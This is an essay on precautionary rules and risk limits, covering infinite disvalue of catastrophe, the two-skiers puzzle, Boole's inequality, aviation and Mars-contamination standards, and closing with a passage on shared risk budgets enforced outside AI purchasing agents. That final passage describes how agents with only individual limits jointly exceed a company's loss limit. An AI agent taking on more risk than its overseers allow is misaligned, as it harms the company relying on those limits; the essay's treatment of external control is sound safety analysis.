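If we treat the end of civilisation as infinitely bad, we can't use expected harm to choose between plans that risk it. A plan with a one in a million chance of ending civilisation and a plan with a one in two chance both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the first.

The same problem arises when environmentalists propose giving nature infinite value. In *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, Colyvan and colleagues (2010) have some sympathy with the motive but argue that infinite values don't achieve what their supporters want. Bartha and DesRoches (2017) explain in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment* that saving a large region of habitat would be no better than saving a small one, and a slim chance of saving a species would be as good as a high one. They propose treating nature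 as infinitely valuable only relative to other things, which would keep its priority without making all such options equal.

Bartha, DesRoches and the philosopher Daniel Steel have since applied a similar idea to precaution. Their rule is to choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider other advantages and disadvantages only to break ties. The rule distinguishes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a one-in-two chance. But Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that it has its own problems.

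Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN replied in a safety review that nature had already produced such collisions many times without harm. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain the critics were wrong. If there was any chance, however small, that they were right, the rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, no matter how great the benefits.

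If we adopted the obvious remedy of ignoring risks below some tiny threshold, a single extra critic might raise a project's estimated risk from just below the threshold to just above it, and a perfectly acceptable project would become unthinkable. Moral rules that forbid any risk above a fixed level raise a similar difficulty.

Leaving the threshold vague doesn't solve the problem either. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a richer economy in return for a chance of human extinction small enough to ignore. God then repeatedly offers a little more money for a tiny bit more risk. If a tiny increase never turns an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one, the government should accept each new offer. After enough of them, the risk is plainly too large to ignore and the government should prefer to have accepted nothing, so its preferences form a cycle. It can avoid the cycle by declaring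 some of the choices impermissible either way, but then it may have no permissible option.

Stefánsson argues against the idea that such a rule is correct in principle, but allows that it may do well in practice, particularly where nobody can estimate the probabilities with confidence. That seems fair, since a crude rule that people follow can do better than a calculation full of invented numbers.

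Treating the catastrophe as a very large but finite loss avoids these difficulties, because each increase in risk then adds a finite amount to the expected loss. Stefánsson cites the philosopher John Broome for the view that the loss must be finite, since a finite species on a finite planet can lose only a finite amount.

Taleb and colleagues also make two claims that are in tension. They call ruin infinitely bad because the lost future would have gone on forever, but they also say that anyone who keeps running a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, which implies a finite future wherever some risk remains. For example, a civilisation with a constant background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year can expect to last about another 10,000 years. An action with a one in a million risk of ending it shortens its expected future by about four days, while a 1% risk shortens it by a century. Plenty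 of benefits might justify losing four days, though few justify losing a century.

If the background hazard shrinks fast enough, the expected future can be infinitely long. But the benefits can then be infinite too, because a permanent improvement would count for as much as a permanent harm.

### When refusing is also dangerous

Suppose a society faces a 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic that would destroy it. Over fifty years, its total risk is 4.9%. A new technology would halve the yearly danger, but introducing it carries a one-time 1% risk of causing the same catastrophe. Adopting it would lower the fifty-year risk to 3.4%. If the one-time risk were 3%, adopting it would raise the total to 5.4%, so the society should refuse.

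A ban on every action that might cause ruin would forbid the technology in both cases, even though the ban makes ruin more likely in the first. Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help, because using the technology and banning it both carry some risk of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues warn that measures to prevent such threats tend to have unforeseen effects and may create new dangers for the whole system, so it is often wiser to remove the cause of a threat than to add something to counter it. They list medical treatments that did serious harm, such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. This presumption is sensible, and in the pandemic example it is a reason to doubt that the one-time risk is as low as 1%. But it can't settle every case, because some threats, such as asteroids, don't come from human activity and can't be removed by doing less of it.

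They answer the complaint that their principle would paralyse society by saying that it covers only *systemic* harm, meaning harm that spreads through a connected system and can destroy all of it. Crossing the road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's, and other people may learn from it. For local dangers like this, it is enough to weigh harms against benefits. They say the same of vaccines, of antibiotics used on a limited scale and of nuclear power in small quantities, because even a terrible reactor accident would not spread across the planet. They would apply the principle to nuclear power on a very large scale.

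This answers the objection that their view would paralyse everyday life, and it makes the view much more moderate than its slogans. It also makes it very important to decide correctly which dangers are systemic. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can do this reliably by studying how a system's parts connect, without estimating probabilities. Their main test case was genetically modified crops.

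### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argue that modified plants can cross with wild relatives and spread irreversibly. They add that almost everyone eats these crops. In 2014 almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, and many processed foods contain corn syrup, oil and starch. Traditional breeders changed plants gradually, and a harmful variety would die out locally before it could spread. Engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato, and farmers can plant the result over vast areas within a few years. Planting large areas with a single crop adds to the danger, as it did in the Irish potato famine.

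The main published criticism is a scathing letter in Nature Biotechnology by Tagliabue (2015), *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*. Tagliabue argues that "genetically modified organisms" are not a single kind of thing with a single kind of risk. Breeders also create new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which alters their genes at random, and people eat these varieties without special testing. Herbicide-tolerant maize has been made both by inserting a gene and by using chemicals or radiation, and the principle as Taleb and colleagues apply it would forbid only the first kind.

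Tagliabue also denies that any crop can spread uncontrollably across the planet, and points out that farmers grow single crops, such as oil palms in Indonesia, over huge areas without genetic engineering. The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia similarly complains that the scenario of a worldwide crop failure ignores "biological realities and constraints".

Taleb and colleagues had already answered some of these objections, raised by another biologist, in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They say their argument comes from probability theory and needs no biological citations, just as calculating roulette odds requires no knowledge of carpentry. They treat single-crop farming and genetic engineering as separate sources of risk that make each other worse, and cite a report documenting modified plants escaping from fields. They insist that evidence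 of harm is irrelevant because the other side must prove safety.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues define genetic modification as a targeted change to an organism's genes. Their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, narrows the term to *transgenics*, the transfer of genes between organisms, and describes this as a distinct class of risk. That meets part of Tagliabue's complaint about the category. But the evidence they offered Charles doesn't support this distinction. They cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that ranks breeding methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. As they point out, three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering. However, the riskiest is the use of radiation or chemicals, and one form of gene transfer between closely related species ranks as safer than ordinary cross-pollination between them. Taleb and colleagues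 reply that the ranking covers genetic side effects and that the order might differ for effects on whole ecosystems. That is possible, but they give no ranking of their own.

The comparison with carpentry fails at the same point. A mathematician can work out the odds on a fair roulette wheel without knowing how to build one, but someone has to examine a particular wheel to find out whether it is fair. Probability theory shows that a danger able to spread everywhere and destroy everything deserves extreme caution, but deciding whether herbicide-tolerant maize is such a danger requires evidence about maize. An escaped gene is evidence that something can spread, but Taleb and colleagues would still need to explain how that could plausibly lead to the collapse of the world's food supply.

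Taleb and colleagues could still argue that the burden of proof is on growers to show that no such route exists. But growers of any widely planted new variety would struggle to show that, including those who use radiation or conventional crossing. Requiring this proof from all of them would forbid much of modern plant breeding, so Taleb and colleagues need biological evidence that transgenic crops are different if they want to require it only for those crops.

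## Should a risk limit apply to each action or to the whole series?

One can set a *risk threshold* and forbid any action whose risk exceeds it, whatever the benefits. Unlike treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad, this allows actions that carry a tiny risk. But if the threshold applies to each action separately, someone can stay below it every time and still run a large total risk. If it applies to the whole series, someone may have to forgo an action only because of what they or other people did earlier.

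Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using examples of actions that might wrongly kill one person. Their arguments apply only partly to catastrophes, because a wrongful killing can happen many times and a catastrophe only once.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) posed the best-known version of the puzzle in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In Tarsney's retelling in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a rescuer with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The rescuer believes it is right to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. The rescuer can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

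Suppose the rescuer may shoot a skier if they are at least 95% certain that the skier is guilty. They are exactly 95% certain about each of two skiers, and one skier's guilt is independent of the other's. The chance that both are guilty is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Shooting both therefore carries a 9.75% risk of killing at least one innocent person, almost twice the 5% that the rule allows. So the rule permits each shot when it is judged separately but forbids the same two shots when they are judged together.

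A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the rescuer needs 99.9% certainty and has exactly that about each skier, they are only 99.8% certain about both.

### Huemer's case against absolute prohibitions

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every view that gives one moral concern absolute priority over another faces this problem. If someone who holds such a view refused to take any risk of doing the forbidden thing, they could hardly act at all, because anything they did might break a promise they had forgotten making. If they refused to act only when they were certain of doing wrong, the prohibition would have almost no effect, because people are almost never certain. If they set a threshold between these extremes, they face the puzzle of the skiers.

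The puzzle conflicts with a principle that Huemer finds very plausible: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when doing one act changes whether the other is right. For example, a bomb-disposal expert might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't change whether the other is innocent.

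A defender of thresholds could reject the principle and apply the threshold to the whole series. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials, using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the limit on the total risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%. Even if each conviction carried only a 1 in 20,000 chance of innocence, a thousandth of that limit, the total risk would pass 5% after just over 1,000 convictions. A million such convictions would include about 50 innocent people, so the courts would have to close to keep within a limit on the whole series.

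Some absolutists forbid only *intentional* harm. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he isn't trying to kill them. Huemer replies that this restriction doesn't help when someone deliberately harms a person who might be innocent, as the rescuer and the courts do. It would help even less with catastrophes, since most people who might accidentally cause one don't intend any harm.

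Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If the certainty of doing a wrong counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of doing it counts with weight p × W. Shooting both skiers then has twice the expected harm and twice the expected benefit of shooting one, so if one shot is right, both are. The drawback is that a large enough benefit could make it right to kill someone whom everyone knows to be innocent.

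### Judging each victim separately

In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that a threshold causes no contradiction if morality rests on the rights of individuals (as described in Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk*, 2018). Neither skier faces more than a 5% risk of being killed while innocent, so neither can object. No one person bears the 9.75% risk that at least one innocent skier is killed, so on their view the rescuer may shoot both.

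This reply requires ignoring how many people are in danger. Huemer imagines a soldier who may not impose more than a 10% risk of wrongful death on anyone. He can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city, because each resident of the ten cities runs only a 10% risk.

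The reply also fails when the same person bears every risk. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug. Each drug's risk is below the threshold, but their combined risk is above it.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, every action endangers the same people again, so considering each person separately gives the same answer as considering the series as a whole.

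### Judging each choice separately

Critics often object that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both offer a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket offers any chance of $2. There seems to be no good reason to choose a dominated option.

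Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The probability that they promised is p. They think keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If they made no promise, they would prefer the game.

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 1 − p |
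| Watching the game without having promised | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |

Painting is at least as good in every row exactly when p is at least 1 − p, that is, when p is at least 50%. So the person must paint if they probably promised. The threshold depends on the details. For example, it falls to 40% if there is a one in three chance that their team will lose and spoil the afternoon.

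Tarsney admits that 50% seems far too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney offers it as a minimum, which leaves room for stricter rules. A 50% limit on the risk of catastrophe would be useless.

To deal with the skiers, Tarsney applies the threshold only to single choices and permits any combination of permitted choices. The rescuer may then shoot both skiers. But suppose one bullet could kill both. Tarsney counts this as two choices if the rescuer could also have shot the skiers separately. If the rescuer can only kill both or neither, it is a single choice with a 9.75% risk, and the rule forbids it. So whether the rescuer may fire that bullet depends on whether they have an option they won't use. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

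Tarsney defends this judgement with a series of small steps. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then surely a thousand people in different places may each do the same, although there is a 99.996% chance that at least one innocent person will die. If so, it seems that one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or a master button with the same effect. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object only when the separate buttons are removed and the master button remains.

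The early steps are convincing because the harms are separate. On average, ten innocent people die and 10,000 are saved. If each action instead carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, one person might still be right to take it in an emergency, but a thousand people could not be. They would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people earlier actions had saved.

### Ranking priorities

Lee-Stronach looks for a rule that keeps strict priorities but can still handle risk. In one example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for driverless vehicles, and believes that no amount of passenger enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. Lee-Stronach first tries a rule like that of Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, under which the official minimises the expected harm to pedestrians and considers enjoyment only to break ties. This avoids the puzzle because the total expected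 harm is the same whether one counts ten decisions or one decision with ten parts.

But options almost never tie exactly, so the official would almost never consider enjoyment. Lee-Stronach therefore lets the official ignore possibilities that are much less likely than the alternatives, for example by odds of 99 to 1. The cut-off should be the one that would work best as a general policy, given how much time and information officials have.

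But any cut-off for ignoring small risks raises the same puzzle. The chance that pedestrians will be careless on weekdays may be small enough to ignore, and so may the chance at weekends, while the chance that they will be careless at some point in the week is not. Lee-Stronach answers that the official must first decide which risks matter. If the concern is that some groups, such as children at weekends, bear more than their share of the risk, the official should look at each period separately. If the danger threatens everyone equally, as a nuclear disaster might, it may matter only whether it happens at all. That is a good reason to assess the series as a whole when the danger is a catastrophe, but it comes from a judgement about what matters, not from the ranking of priorities.

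Lee-Stronach's later paper *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose a rule permits some risks, forbids others, and applies a fixed limit to each action without comparing the action with its alternatives. In a sufficiently varied world, the rule's verdict on some actions will depend on whether we describe them separately or together. Defenders of the rule could insist that there is only one correct way to divide behaviour into actions, but they would need an independent reason for choosing it.

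Lee-Stronach prefers rules that compare the available options. One is the strict ranking, under which the slightest extra chance of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit, even a certain one. Another puts a ceiling on the total value of lesser benefits, so that each additional one counts for less. The ceiling permits more sensible trade-offs between risks, but its defenders have to explain why curing one person's headache should matter less because other people's have been cured.

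### Can one ignore negligible risks?

Many people would ignore risks below some tiny level. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, illustrates the appeal of this with a mugger who promises to repay the victim with a fantastic reward. If the victim gives weight to every possibility, however unlikely, the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good deal.

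The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. Parfit (1981) wrote that it may be irrational to worry about a one in a million chance of killing one person, but that most of us don't think it irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million people. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) also warns against ignoring small chances that people take many times. Suppose 100 reactors each have 100 parts, and each part has a one in a million chance per day of causing a disaster. An engineer who ignored risks of that size would approve every part, but the chance of a disaster within 100 days would be 63%.

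Barrington shows that ignoring small risks can cause problems even with a single action. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's goes astray, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris can't ignore a 0.4% risk, so he may not fire. Doris faces two possibilities of 0.2% each, so she ignores both and fires. By dividing the possibilities finely enough, she could ignore a risk of any size.

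One can solve Doris's problem by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the catastrophe could happen and comparing the total with the threshold. But if it is arbitrary to apply the threshold separately to two ways one missile could go astray, it seems just as arbitrary to apply it separately to the tests of two missiles.

Barrington adds that people who ignore risks below a threshold have no reason to prefer a risk a thousand times below it to one just below it, or to care whether the accident would kill one person or a million.

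Refusing to ignore tiny chances can also lead to strange conclusions. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a *reckless* view on which a one in a trillion chance of an immensely long happy life is better than a guaranteed 100 more years. Someone who held this view would accept almost certain death for that chance. The *timid* alternative, which is also strange, holds that beyond some point no increase in the prize can make up for even a slightly lower chance of winning it.

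This is a difficulty for anyone who weighs tiny chances of enormous outcomes. But it doesn't justify ignoring the risk from each reactor part, because the combined chance of disaster from all the parts isn't tiny.

### Three rules compared

Suppose a company plans 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. Doing them all carries a total risk of 9.5%. Each action brings the same benefit, and a catastrophe would destroy everything the company started with and all the benefits so far. The company could limit the risk of each action to 1 in 5,000, limit the risk of the whole series to 1%, or maximise expected value. To maximise expected value, it needs to know how much is at stake, which the table gives in units of one action's benefit. According to the burglar's formula, the company should continue until the stake reaches 9,999 units.

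| Rule | Actions taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 5,000 per action | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| At most 1% for the series | 100 | 1.0% |
| Expected value, initial stake of 5,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Expected value, initial stake of 9,500 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Expected value, initial stake of 1 million | 0 | 0% |

Now suppose the company groups the same actions into 100 projects of ten. Each project has a risk of about 1 in 1,000, so if the limit per action is applied to projects, it forbids them all. The company could also get a forbidden project approved by splitting it into ten parts. The limit on the series still permits 100 actions, now grouped into ten projects, and the expected-value results barely change.

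The limit on the series is flawed in a different way, because it ignores benefits. It would permit 100 pointless actions and then forbid one that could end a plague. It can also rule out every option. Lee-Stronach imagines a doctor who must give each of 30 patients one of two drugs. Drug A has a 90% chance of being right for any given patient, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A has only a 4% chance of harming nobody, and every other plan has a lower chance. A 95% limit on the risk of harming someone would therefore forbid every plan, although giving everyone drug A is clearly best. A limit on the series needs a further rule for these cases, such as choosing the plan with the lowest risk.

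Expected value handles both problems, but in the table, whether the company should take all 1,000 actions or none depends entirely on the estimate of what a catastrophe would destroy. A limit on the series is cruder, but people who disagree about the value of the future may still agree on one.

### Risks already survived

Suppose the company adopts the 1% limit and completes 100 actions safely. Those actions can no longer cause a catastrophe, and another 100 would again carry a risk of 1%. If the limit covers only future risks, the company can keep approving 100 more. After 100 such rounds, it will have taken a total risk of 63%, even though it never planned to take more than 1% at a time.

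If the limit includes past risks, the company has to stop, even though its next action is no more dangerous than its first. A new competitor could still take the same action. Tarsney finds a similar result implausible in the case of the thousand killings, because it allows one person to take a risk but forbids another to take it merely for having used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

A limit that starts again after every success does not limit the total risk, which is the reason to count past risks anyway. The company wanted to keep the chance of catastrophe across its whole programme below 1%, and it can do that only by sticking to the original plan. Someone who maximises expected value, like the burglar, counts past gains instead of past risks.

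Lee-Stronach discusses a related question about a donor who chooses between a small chance of saving a life and curing many headaches for certain. Each extra headache cured counts for less than the one before. If the count restarted with every donation, giving in instalments would be better than giving all at once, even if it cured the same headaches. But if the count never restarted, headaches cured centuries ago would affect what the donor should do today. Lee-Stronach suggests that past choices count as long as the same people still have unmet claims, because repeated neglect of them adds up. By that reasoning, risks to a whole population would keep counting as long as the people who bore them were alive.

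Any limit on a series must specify when the series begins and ends, because a limit of 1% per year is much looser than 1% per century.

### When several people share the series

Huemer raises the same question about juries. If each jury has to count the risks all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every conviction until nobody can meet it. If jurors count only their own past risks, people on the same jury may need different standards. A new juror might need to be 95% certain of guilt, while a juror who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% certain.

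Both results are absurd for trials, where each mistake harms a different defendant. With a shared catastrophe, however, ignoring what other people do is much worse. If 100 companies each kept their own total risk to 1%, everyone would face a 63% risk. Limiting that danger requires one limit for all the companies together.

If companies shared one limit, any of them could use up the whole allowance on something trivial, which would give the others a reason to act first. To prevent this, someone would have to know what every company was doing and decide how much risk each could take, as engineers do when they divide a risk budget among the parts of a machine.

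## How can a limit on total risk be shared out among many actions?

The usual method is to give each action an allowance of risk, with the allowances adding up to no more than the limit. Engineers can do this without knowing how the risks of different actions are related, because the chance that at least one action causes a catastrophe never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

### Boole's inequality

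Mathematicians call this rule Boole's inequality. Suppose one action would cause a catastrophe with probability P(A) and another with probability P(B). The chance that at least one of them would is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is there because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases where both would fail twice. It can't be negative, so the total is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding a third action to the pair, then a fourth and so on, gives

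total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The relation between the risks only affects how far the total falls below the sum. For ten actions with a 1% risk each, the sum is 10%, and the true total could be:

| How the failures are related | Total risk |
|---|---|
| At most one of the ten would ever fail | 10% |
| Independent | 9.6% |
| All ten would fail together or not at all | 1% |

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use these three cases to ask how much caution the inequality adds. If the actions are independent and the limit is 1%, it adds almost nothing, because allowances that add up to 1% give a true risk of at least 0.995%. If all the actions share one flaw, it adds a lot, because each action could safely have been given the whole limit. Ono and colleagues think most planning problems are closer to the top row of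 the table. For example, a vehicle that crashes into one obstacle usually doesn't go on to crash into another.

### Equal and unequal shares

The simplest method is to give every action an equal share of the limit. With a limit of 1% and 100 actions, each may carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. This wastes part of the limit if some actions need more than that and others need hardly any.

In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams developed a way to move unused risk allowance to where it is useful. Their example is a racing driver who wants to finish quickly while keeping the chance of hitting a wall below a fixed limit. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a sensible driver takes nearly all the risk at the corners.

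The method starts with equal allowances and finds the fastest route they permit. It then works out how much risk the route carries at each point. Where the route uses less than its allowance, the method takes away some of the surplus and divides it equally among the points that use their full allowance. It then finds the fastest route again, and repeats these steps until the route stops improving. The route never gets slower, because the old route is still permitted after unused allowance is removed, and larger allowances only add options.

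Suppose the limit is 1% and the course has four straights and one corner. The car strays sideways from its planned line by a random distance, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. On each straight the driver can stay four metres from the nearest wall without losing any time, at a risk of only 0.003%. At the corner, a 0.2% allowance means planning to pass 2.88 metres from the wall. If each round moves half of the unused allowance, the figures change as follows:

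| Round | Allowance per straight | Allowance for the corner | Distance from the wall at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200% | 0.200% | 2.88 m |
| 1 | 0.102% | 0.594% | 2.52 m |
| 2 | 0.052% | 0.790% | 2.41 m |
| 3 | 0.028% | 0.889% | 2.37 m |
| After many rounds | 0.003% | 0.987% | 2.33 m |

The allowances in each row add up to 1%, apart from rounding. But the driver's actual risk has risen from 0.21% to 1%, because equal shares left most of the limit unused. The method gets the most speed out of a given limit, but it does not reduce danger. A driver who prefers the lower risk to saving half a metre at the corner should keep the original route and lower the limit to 0.21%.

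The method can also stop too early. If a course has two corners and both use their full allowance, the method has no surplus to move, even if shifting some risk from one corner to the other would save time. Ono and Williams point out that a plan can use every allowance fully without being the best one. In the best plan, a little more risk would save the same amount of time at either corner, just as in the best mix of safety spending and cancelled actions, an extra dollar put towards either would remove the same amount of hazard.

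Engineers still use this approach. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) describe Boole's inequality as a standard tool for such problems and say that fixing the shares in advance often makes plans too cautious.

*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) proposes a simulated market for dividing a risk limit among several vehicles. Each vehicle works out how much risk it would buy at a given price, and the price changes until their total demand equals the limit. This directs risk to the vehicles that gain most from it, but it works only if they report their demand honestly and take no more risk than they have bought.

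The limit can also depend on the benefits. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, imagine an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. A low fixed limit would keep it away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples were beside them, while a high one would let it risk destruction for slightly better samples. Ayton and Williams instead let the permitted risk rise with the expected scientific reward, but by less and less as the reward grows. This answers the objection that a limit on a series ignores benefits, though mission planners must then decide how much risk each level of reward justifies.

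### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators divided their limit equally, and they had to guess the number of shares. They started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours.

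Nobody could tell whether a design met this target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as losing all control of the elevators, and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Sassofia (2024), a training company, writes in an article on the European standards that the regulators chose the figure 100 "arbitrarily". The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same derivation, and says that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

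With this division, the team that designs the brakes can check its own work without waiting for the team that designs the flight controls. But the total risk can exceed the intended limit if an aircraft has more catastrophic failure conditions than guessed. If it had 300, each exactly at its limit, the accident rate would be three times the intended rate. A manufacturer could also gain an extra allowance by describing one failure condition as two. Any limit that applies to each item separately has this weakness. Many conditions may be well below their limits, which would leave some room for error.

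The current American rule contains no such number. It requires that each catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The accompanying definitions, dated August 2024 in the CustomsMobile copy, describe an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The usual figure of less than one in a billion per flight hour comes from guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, according to an encyclopaedia article on it. The latest version of that guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), offers an acceptable way to comply with the rule but not the only one.

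If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 100,000 hours, the fleet will fly 100 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, so it is reasonable to expect that it won't. But 100 such conditions would cause ten accidents on average, so regulators have to consider the total risk when they set the limit for each condition.

The ban on single failures protects against wrongly assuming that failures are independent. Engineers usually reach one in a billion by multiplying probabilities. If a main system fails once in 10,000 flight hours and its backup once in 100,000, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a billion, provided that the failures are independent, a condition Boole's inequality doesn't need. When the FAA proposed the rule, it therefore defined a single failure to include any set of events that a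 manufacturer can't show to be independent. An engine fire that destroys both systems counts as one failure, however reliable each system is by itself.

*14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Aviation carries on after such a crash, and investigators can use it to find out which estimates were wrong.

### Contaminating Mars

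Space agencies faced a similar problem with Mars. If microbes from Earth grew and spread there, the contamination could never be undone, and scientists might never be able to find out whether the planet had life of its own. In *Spacecraft Sterilization Standards and Contamination of Mars* (1965), the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman calculated a sterilization standard for each spacecraft from the acceptable chance of contamination during the whole search for life and the number of missions the search would need.

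COSPAR, the international committee on space research, had already adopted provisional limits in 1964. A spacecraft meant to land had to have a chance below 1 in 10,000 of carrying a single living organism. An unsterilised spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit the planet could have a chance of no more than 3 in 100,000 of hitting it by accident. COSPAR later set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating the planet during the whole period of biological exploration, to be shared among the countries that sent missions. Ten missions with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each would reach that limit.

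To show that a mission stayed within its share, engineers estimated how many microbes the spacecraft would carry and multiplied this by the chances that a microbe would survive the journey, escape the spacecraft and grow on Mars. They could count the microbes on a spacecraft before launch, but nobody knew the chance that one would grow, and estimates differed by many powers of ten. The same spacecraft could look far too dangerous or perfectly safe, depending on which estimate was chosen.

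In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced these calculations with categories based on the destination and the type of mission. Later versions of the rules allow an ordinary Mars lander to carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, and engineers swab the lander to check this.

The change gave engineers a standard they could verify, but it also removed the limit on the total. Ten landers that each meet the standard may together carry ten times as many spores as one, and the standard doesn't get stricter as missions accumulate. COSPAR kept a probability limit for Europa, where each mission must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean under the ice.

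### A shared budget for AI agents

Computer scientists have recently proposed risk budgets for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as placing orders or editing databases. Companies can run many agents at once, and together these may take far too much risk even if each stays within its own limits.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. A typical order is for about $15,000, and the company can usually recover about three-quarters of that if it changes its mind. The company wants to risk losing no more than $250,000 in a day. Normally the agents buy at different times and stay within this daily loss limit, but a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once.

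When the agents had only individual limits, they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs of the simulation, by a factor of 2.4 on average. They never exceeded it when they shared a budget.

The researchers then varied the number of agents while keeping the company's limit at $250,000. With only individual limits, ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 by a factor of 48. The factor is proportional to the number of agents, since 1,000 is 20 times 50 and 48 is 20 times 2.4. A company with 1,000 agents might be willing to lose more than $250,000. But it would still have to notice the problem and tighten every agent's limit as the group grew, whereas a shared budget needs no adjustment.

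Equal shares would work badly here because an agent could never place an order above about $9,600, even on a day when the other 49 bought nothing. Each of the 50 agents would get $5,000, and the system deducts 52 cents from that for every dollar ordered, because 95% of orders lose less than 52 cents per dollar. A shared account lets any agent draw on whatever the others haven't used.

### Reserving before acting

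Software outside the agents' control enforces the shared risk budget. Before an agent places an order, the software calculates how much risk to count against the budget and checks whether that amount fits within the limits for the agent, its team and the company. If it does, the software reserves the amount in all three budgets in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same part of a budget. It deducts the amount permanently when the order goes through and releases it if the agent cancels. If the amount doesn't fit, the agent isn't allowed to place the order.

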